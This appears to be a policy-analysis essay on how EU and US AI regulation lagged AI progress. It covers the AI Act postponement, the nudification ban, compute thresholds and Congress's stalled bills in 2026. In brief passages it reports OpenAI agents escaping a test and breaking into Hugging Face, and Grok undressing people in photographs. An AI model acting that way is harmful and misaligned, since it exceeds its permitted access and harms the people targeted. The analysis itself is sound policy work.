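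The official explanation, in the amendment's opening paragraphs, is that technical standards were late, states were slow to appoint regulators, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. Standards matter because the Act is vague. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. A standard turns that requirement into tests a company can run, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act. The bodies work by consensus among national delegations, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025.

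The Commission was late too. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* reports that it missed its February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act also allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if standards didn't arrive, and the amendment lists those specifications among what was missing. A company in mid-2026 could fairly complain that nobody had told it how to comply, but the Commission was responsible for some of the lateness it gave as a reason for the postponement.

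Critics have a good argument that the postponement will let some high-risk systems avoid the duties. A system already on sale when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and the amendment makes clear that this exemption also covers new copies of the same model sold later. So a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 can stay on the market indefinitely without meeting the duties, although public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to bring them into line. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament from Germany, called the exemption a loophole, according to HumanXAI (2026). Its size depends on what counts as a significant change. Most AI products change often, so many could lose the exemption within a year or two, but it also gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone.

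Critics also blame lobbying. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one. In the headline of their Reuters report, *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) describe the proposal as coming "after Big Tech pushback". *What does the Digital Omnibus propose for the EU AI Act*, by Slaughter and May, a law firm that advises large companies, also mentions "intense lobbying" for a delay.

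The order of events doesn't prove that lobbying caused the delay, since the standards were late regardless of lobbying. Lawmakers' change to the Commission's plan is better evidence. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the Commission wanted the duties to start six months (for the listed uses) or 12 months (for products) after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council dropped this trigger and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily. But if late standards had been the whole problem, the trigger would have been a better solution, because the duties could have started sooner if the standards were ready sooner.

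Some supporters openly wanted fewer rules. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who shared the job, said the amendment would give companies legal certainty while preserving the law's structure. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

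The AI Act was also one of many EU laws targeted for simplification. In October 2024, national leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's weak competitiveness. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Commission's response, ten packages to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to car making. Legislators would probably have come under pressure to reopen the AI Act even if AI had stopped improving in 2024.

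The harm from the sixteen-month postponement depends more on how many employers, banks and schools start using the AI tools these duties cover before December 2027 than on how quickly AI capabilities grow. Time horizons would grow about fivefold in sixteen months at METR's long-run rate, or about 22-fold at the rate it reported in November 2026, but a biased recruitment tool harms applicants whether or not AI can complete a 27-hour software task.

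### Parts of the Act built for change

EU legislators expected to update the Act and included three ways of doing so. The strongest is the delegated act, which lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without a new one. The Commission can use it to add uses to the high-risk list, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But the Commission can add uses only within areas already on the list, such as employment or education. Adding an area or a ban requires a new law. Leaving bans to elected legislators is defensible, since a ban can put a company out of business, but it makes the most urgent kind of change the slowest.

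Codes of practice are faster to write. The Commission invited about 1,000 participants to help independent experts write a code for general-purpose models. Work began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, two months after the deadline but three weeks before the model rules applied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. A code can be written quickly partly because it has less legal force. The Omnibus describes these codes as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to make them binding.

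*Article 112* of the Act also requires the European Commission to review the bans and the high-risk list every year. A broader review of the list's areas and the transparency rules is due by August 2028, and a review of the whole Act by August 2029, with each repeated every four years. Four years is about the time from ChatGPT's release to December 2026. If a review finds that the bans should change, the Commission can only propose the change, which then has to go through Parliament and the Council.

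### How long the nudification ban took

Nudification apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. The technology began to spread in 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), so it was well known when the Commission proposed the AI Act. When the first bans applied in February 2025, the Commission explained eight of them, listed in Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). They covered practices such as emotion recognition at work and scraping faces from the internet, but not nudification. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on nudification either.

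Around the turn of the year, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began undressing people in photographs when users asked. The victims included Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, whom Grok showed in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Members of Parliament, led by Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pushed for a ban. By March 2026 both Parliament and the Council had added one to their versions of the Omnibus. The ban became law on 27 July and has applied since 2 December.

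| Starting point | Time until the ban applied |
|---|---|
| Nudification tools begin to spread (2017) | about 9 years |
| The AI Act enters into force without a ban (August 2024) | 28 months |
| The Grok scandal (around New Year 2026) | 11 months |
| Parliament and Council agree on the ban (May 2026) | 7 months |

Almost all of the nine years passed in the first stage of the policy lag, before legislators took the problem seriously. They then passed the ban in about seven months and gave companies four more to comply. Misjudged growth explains little of the delay, because what the apps did was already visible in 2019. Lagodinsky told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools to deal with the problem "and perhaps also sufficient determination". The history fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of limited attention better, because little changed for years and then policy changed suddenly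 after a scandal.

The 11 months also depended on luck. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and it had proposed the Omnibus, which reopened the Act, six weeks before the scandal broke. Without the Omnibus, supporters of a ban would first have had to persuade the Commission to draft a separate bill.

The ban's wording shows that legislators had learned not to regulate general-purpose AI by its stated purpose alone. It covers systems whose purpose is to make such images, and any system that foreseeably can make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second part applies regardless of what the provider says the system is for, so it can cover a chatbot like Grok.

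Enforcement of the ban has started slowly. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to a German think tank that UA.News cites. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators, despite an August 2025 deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about nudification apps, but its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Providers face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines should worry a large company much more than an anonymous website outside the EU.

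### Bargaining, lobbying and the technology

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, blames slow regulation on "frameworks designed for gradual technological change". That explains only a small part of the time the AI Act took. The assumption that each AI system has one purpose accounts for at most about a year of the 39 months between the Act's proposal and its entry into force. It also made the law complicated, which was its more lasting effect. Most of the remaining time went on ordinary bargaining within and between Parliament and the Council, and on formal steps such as translation and legal checks.

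Lobbying seems to have affected the content of the original Act more than its timing. In a September 2022 letter published by BSA, a software trade association, for example, business groups opposed covering general-purpose AI at all. Lobbying probably mattered more for the postponement. Late standards and missing regulators would have justified some delay without any pressure from companies, but they don't explain why lawmakers chose the longest delay on offer and dropped the trigger that could have shortened it. Industry pressure and the wider campaign for competitiveness explain that better, though the evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. The official reasons for the postponement don't mention the speed of AI progress.

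Bargaining among 27 states took up little of the time in 2026. The April note lists five open disputes, which Parliament and the Council settled within three weeks, often by compromise. Parliament wanted to give existing AI generators three months to start marking their output as artificial, and the Council wanted six, so they agreed on four. Parliament also wanted to move all product laws out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Council had found no support for this among the states, but it agreed to move machinery.

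The amendment took eight months, which counts against the Centre for Future Generations' prediction that the Act would be difficult to amend. But Parliament and the Council had a deadline. If they had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have started without the standards, which most governments wanted to avoid. A proposal to add duties for AI companies would have no such deadline, because the companies could carry on as before if the talks failed.

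## Computing-power thresholds written into law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings the Act's strictest duties for such models, if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. American rules have used a threshold ten times higher, $10^{26}$. Lawmakers wanted a test that developers could apply before a model existed, and a count of calculations is one of the few that qualify. But the capabilities a developer can get from a given number of calculations change every year.

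### What the number counts

A developer trains a language model by having it predict text, piece by piece, and adjusting its internal settings (its parameters) after each batch of predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of pieces of text, called tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

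Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance because they choose its number of parameters ($N$) and amount of training data ($D$) before training starts. Lawmakers would rather regulate models by their capabilities, but those can't be tested until the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also lists compute's objectivity as an advantage, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that large amounts of compute are easy to detect and that few companies make the chips. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year.

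| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | $10^{26}$ | Report training plans and safety tests to the federal government | The secretary of commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Publish a report with each new model; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | The state legislature |

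*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned before SB 53, calls thresholds imperfect because most risks rise continuously, while a threshold divides models into two groups. It accepts them as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure.

### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and better training data let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. To make such an estimate, Epoch AI's researchers use benchmark results to place models on one scale of ability, then work out statistically how much of the rise in the best models' ability came from extra training compute. They attribute the rest to software.

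If an ability needs $C_0$ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ every year, then after $t$ years it needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

The table starts from $10^{26}$ operations. It includes threefold and 60-fold gains because *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range that widely.

| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until $10^{25}$ is enough |
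|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 15 months |
| 60-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 7 months |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that needed $10^{26}$ operations when he signed the bill would need about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ in December 2026.

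This calculation assumes that the gain stays constant from year to year and is the same for every ability. An average over benchmarks may be a poor guide to how little computing power someone would need to train a model to help design a pathogen. The calculation also assumes that every developer has the latest methods, which leading companies try to keep secret.

Another assumption is that an improvement helps small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more. In an example with invented numbers, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If real improvements behave like this, the computing needed for an ability could fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ operations on schedule but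 take much longer to reach $10^{22}$, so the right-hand side of the table is more reliable than the far end of the two-year column.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave evidence that the American threshold already misses some of the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets scored on them. A commenter there notes that because Kaplan wrote "most", Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more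 than $10^{26}$.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic despite the disclosure, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires developers to publish a report at release only for models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, though a competitor with equally efficient methods might not.

It also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, remarked in a post that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A developer can count its own operations, but most keep the total secret, so anyone else has to trust the company's figure or get access to its records.

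Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with the disclosure, because a company can use enormous compute on thousands of experiments and then train the final model with little. A threshold for a single training run doesn't cover the compute used in those experiments.

### Computing for longer when answering

A model can also gain ability after training if it does more computing for each answer. Suppose a model writes a correct program in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test can recognise a correct program. If the user lets it try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is

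$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The model's success rate on the task has risen from 10% to 88% with no change in its training compute. Reasoning models use extra computing less crudely, by working through many intermediate steps before they answer. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. It found strong evidence in three and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

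Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much can change after pretraining, the main stage of training. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
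| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4o but scored far higher on tests. Some of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which both the AI Act and SB 53 count as training. Neither law covers the computing a model does while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them imposes duties based on this computing.

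*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale:

$$a \log C_{\text{training}} + b \log C_{\text{answering}}$$

Counting the computing power a model uses to answer would better indicate its ability but would be harder to use as a legal test. Customers may let a model work for anywhere from a second to a week, and the developer can't know before release how long they will choose. A law would have to set a standard amount of answering time, and that number would go out of date too.

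Developers have other ways to get a strong model with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It also notes that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

Everything so far is a reason to lower a threshold, but the pressure in Brussels has been to raise it. As chips improve and investment grows, more developers can afford a training run of any given size. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass $10^{25}$ operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the American law firm Orrick, similarly warned that SB 53 might gradually cover more developers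 than legislators intended.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. It needs to rise with training budgets if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, and to fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger. The AI Act is closer to the first kind of law, since it targets capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and the legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous enough to need new legislation.

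Kaplan's disclosure complicates the European case for a higher threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to $10^{26}$, the presumption would no longer cover dozens of ordinary models, as intended, but it would also exclude some of the strongest.

### The power to change it

All three rules included a way to update the threshold, so their drafters evidently didn't expect it to last. The executive order allowed the secretary of commerce to set new technical conditions. The department's draft reporting rule of September 2024 kept the threshold at $10^{26}$, and President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

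Article 51 of the AI Act, as given in *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to amend the threshold as the technology evolves, using delegated acts, which need no new law. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, 20 months after the Act entered into force, experts and national governments were asking for an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping the law adaptable and keeping it predictable. Companies plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply.

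California deliberately chose a slower procedure. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power and instead told the state's Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt a change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature followed them in its next regular session, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the law. A sixfold yearly gain would compound to about 56-fold in that time.

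The change to SB 53 was part of a compromise with the bill's opponents. Some of them stood to benefit from a law that was hard to expand, but it is also reasonable to object to letting one official decide who must obey a law. The same objection came up in July 2026 over the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw called the bill awful because the regulator could move its thresholds. People can object for either reason without misjudging how fast algorithms improve.

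The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's dilemma. Policymakers may choose badly if they act early, but waiting for evidence may leave people unprotected. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can use. It also expects California's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A threshold that excludes strong models would also leave gaps in the evidence for revising the threshold.

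### The threshold as a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. *Beyond Training* calls thresholds a "useful pre-screen" for models that deserve a closer look, and other researchers it discusses want regulators to combine thresholds with capability tests and monitoring after release. Regulators can accept some errors from a simple first check if a more careful second one corrects them.

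The AI Act has such a second step. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. SB 53 has no equivalent way to cover a model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, however capable it is. The defence is therefore much stronger for the AI Act.

A filter also works best when the threshold is low, because a second step can exempt a harmless model but can't examine one the filter missed. Anthropic called $10^{26}$ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. At a rate of sixfold a year, the lower threshold would roughly restore what $10^{26}$ meant in September 2025,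 but only temporarily.

In SB 53's best-known failure, the law didn't cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state said that the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting incidents, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies have to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. A lower compute threshold wouldn't have changed that, although McCandlish, by ITHome's account, attributes the failure to the law's reliance on the compute threshold.

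### Tests, revenue and spending

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to know. But a developer has to train at least part of a model before testing it, so the results come late, and the tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. If a law used them to decide who is covered, small developers would have to pay for tests just to learn that they were exempt. The results can also be hard to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

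In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models are now below 0.8. But a limit based on loss alone would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it difficult to compare companies. Kaplan prefers a mixture of measures, including capability benchmarks and outside auditors working inside companies.

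Revenue and spending are easier to verify, since companies already have accountants and auditors. SB 53 uses revenue to decide which companies have its heavier duties, and the FRONTIER Act would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Better algorithms don't weaken a revenue threshold the way they weaken a compute threshold. However, revenue describes a company rather than its models, and a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it sold anything. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover that start-up, and would also count the experiments that a compute threshold for a single training run leaves out.

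The cost of a single training run is a worse basis for a threshold. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined compute with cost. For fine-tuned models, it set the cost threshold at $10 million at average cloud prices, adjusted each year for inflation, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The price of computation tends to fall while most other prices rise, so developers could do more and more training before reaching the limit.

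A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets several size thresholds, any one of which is enough, including $500 million a year in AI research spending, $500 million in AI revenue, 500 AI staff or $10^{26}$ operations. It also includes a separate test of capability. Several thresholds are harder to evade than one, though a company near several of them would have more to dispute. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts that proposal, the compute threshold will matter less, because developers below it will have duties too.

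## The US Congress in autumn 2026

California had a law on the most advanced AI models by September 2025. A year later Congress had still not passed one, and the heads of the companies it would regulate began calling for a slowdown. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Within a week the House of Representatives had left to campaign for the November elections without passing an AI safety bill.

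### Four legislative days

When Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, also called for immediate action, and Chuck Schumer, his counterpart in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

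Speaker Mike Johnson, the Republican who largely controls the House's schedule, had already rejected emergency legislation in a CNN interview on 13 September. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that the House cancelled nearly two weeks of votes because Republicans were anxious to start campaigning, so the shortage of time was partly a choice.

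The Senate stayed until the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

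That same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its terms include internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By then, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and decided not to release its newest one.

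### The bills

Members of Congress had many proposals to choose from. The table lists the main ones, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

| Bill and main sponsors | What it would do | Position at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk; override some state laws | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
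| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat; Moran, Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown | No House vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Republican) | Require a kill switch that only the company controls | One senator blocked it on 16 September |
| Testing bill (Hawley, Republican; Blumenthal, Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks such as loss of control | No Senate vote |
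| Commerce Committee bill (Thune and Cruz, Republicans; Klobuchar, Democrat) | Unpublished | Talks stalled |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, independent; Casar, Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (Husted, Republican) | Make state regulators consider charging data centres for grid upgrades | Passed the House 417–3, failed in the Senate |

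John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that passing an AI bill before the elections would be impossible by the ordinary route. He therefore asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Nobody objected to two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax authority, and the Senate passed them in its last days before the campaign (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

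The bill that got furthest, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was about electricity costs. On 30 September it won 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. Most Democrats opposed it because it only required regulators to consider a standard. They also had an electoral reason, since its sponsor, Jon Husted, was defending a seat in Ohio and needed something to show voters who were angry about data centres.

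### Arguments for waiting

Johnson said Congress should "handle this new technology like we have others in the past", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. To him, that meant making AI safe without stifling American innovation. He thought companies that wanted to slow down could do so without a law, and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He also said any action had "got to be done right" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

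The argument about China is a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced development, but it applies much less to a duty to report incidents or keep an off switch. Johnson trusts voluntary restraint, but a week after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Even if the suit fails, competitors who agree to slow down take a legal risk that Congress could remove.

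Paul warned that an open-ended kill-switch rule could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligent AI first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The EU's trouble with general-purpose models suggests his worry about scope was reasonable. But Kennedy's bill was about advanced models, and senators could have narrowed its definitions without waiting for a committee's report.

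Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted companies to work out their own rules before Congress wrote some of them into law. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, accepted in April that Congress could not write technical requirements as fast as AI changes. She still wanted Congress to set lasting principles soon and leave the testing methods to a federal standards agency, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court*.

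### Arguments for acting at once

Supporters of immediate action were mostly worried about losing control of AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that people must be able to turn off a system that goes rogue. The risk was no longer hypothetical. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, and in September companies disclosed more incidents, some involving US government websites.

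Waiting may also make oversight harder. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, the evidence Paul wanted might become harder to collect while a committee looked for it. Kennedy rejected the study because it would mean more delay.

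### Ten years of hearings

Congress had been studying AI for a decade. Cruz chaired its first AI hearing in November 2016. Lawmakers cited warnings from Musk, but witnesses dismissed his predictions or said they were many years away, according to Voonze's *As A.I. Booms, Lawmakers Struggle to Understand the Technology*. In early 2023, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had failed to pass a bill on auditing algorithms, said the subject "doesn't feel urgent for members".

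ChatGPT changed that within months. In May 2023 The Messenger's *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI* counted four AI bills so far that year. By July there were more than 20, and Amodei told a Senate hearing, "Whatever we do, we have to do it fast." Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, remarked on the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI* also describes a voluntary testing pact between the White House and seven AI companies. Trump's accord of September 2026 took much the same approach.

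Two large reports followed in 2024. A bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer. In December a House task force, led by Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, made 89 recommendations. It advised an incremental approach, as Lindblom might have done, because AI was changing too fast for any one law to be final. The risk in that advice is that Congress might not take the first step. Leaders of both parties greeted such efforts "with a shrug", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

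Congress did pass one notable AI law in this period. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours. It was signed 11 months after it was introduced. Its Senate sponsors were Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, whose safety talks stalled in 2026. But the victims of such images were already visible, hardly anyone in Congress defended the practice, and both the president and the first lady supported the bill.

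Between the July 2023 hearing and November 2026, the longest time horizon METR measured grew roughly 300-fold.

### The dispute over state laws

State legislatures moved much faster than Congress. In 2025 they considered 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California alone added more than two dozen laws on AI and children's online safety in September 2026. According to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), some require human involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and others protect children who use companion chatbots. The state will also certify independent AI evaluators.

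Technology companies complain that they can't follow 50 sets of rules and want a federal law that overrides state laws, known as preemption. Many Democrats oppose preemption, and so do Republicans who want states to make their own decisions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried other routes. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Their effect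 has been uneven. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Connecticut's governor signed a broad new law even though a trade group had asked for a veto.

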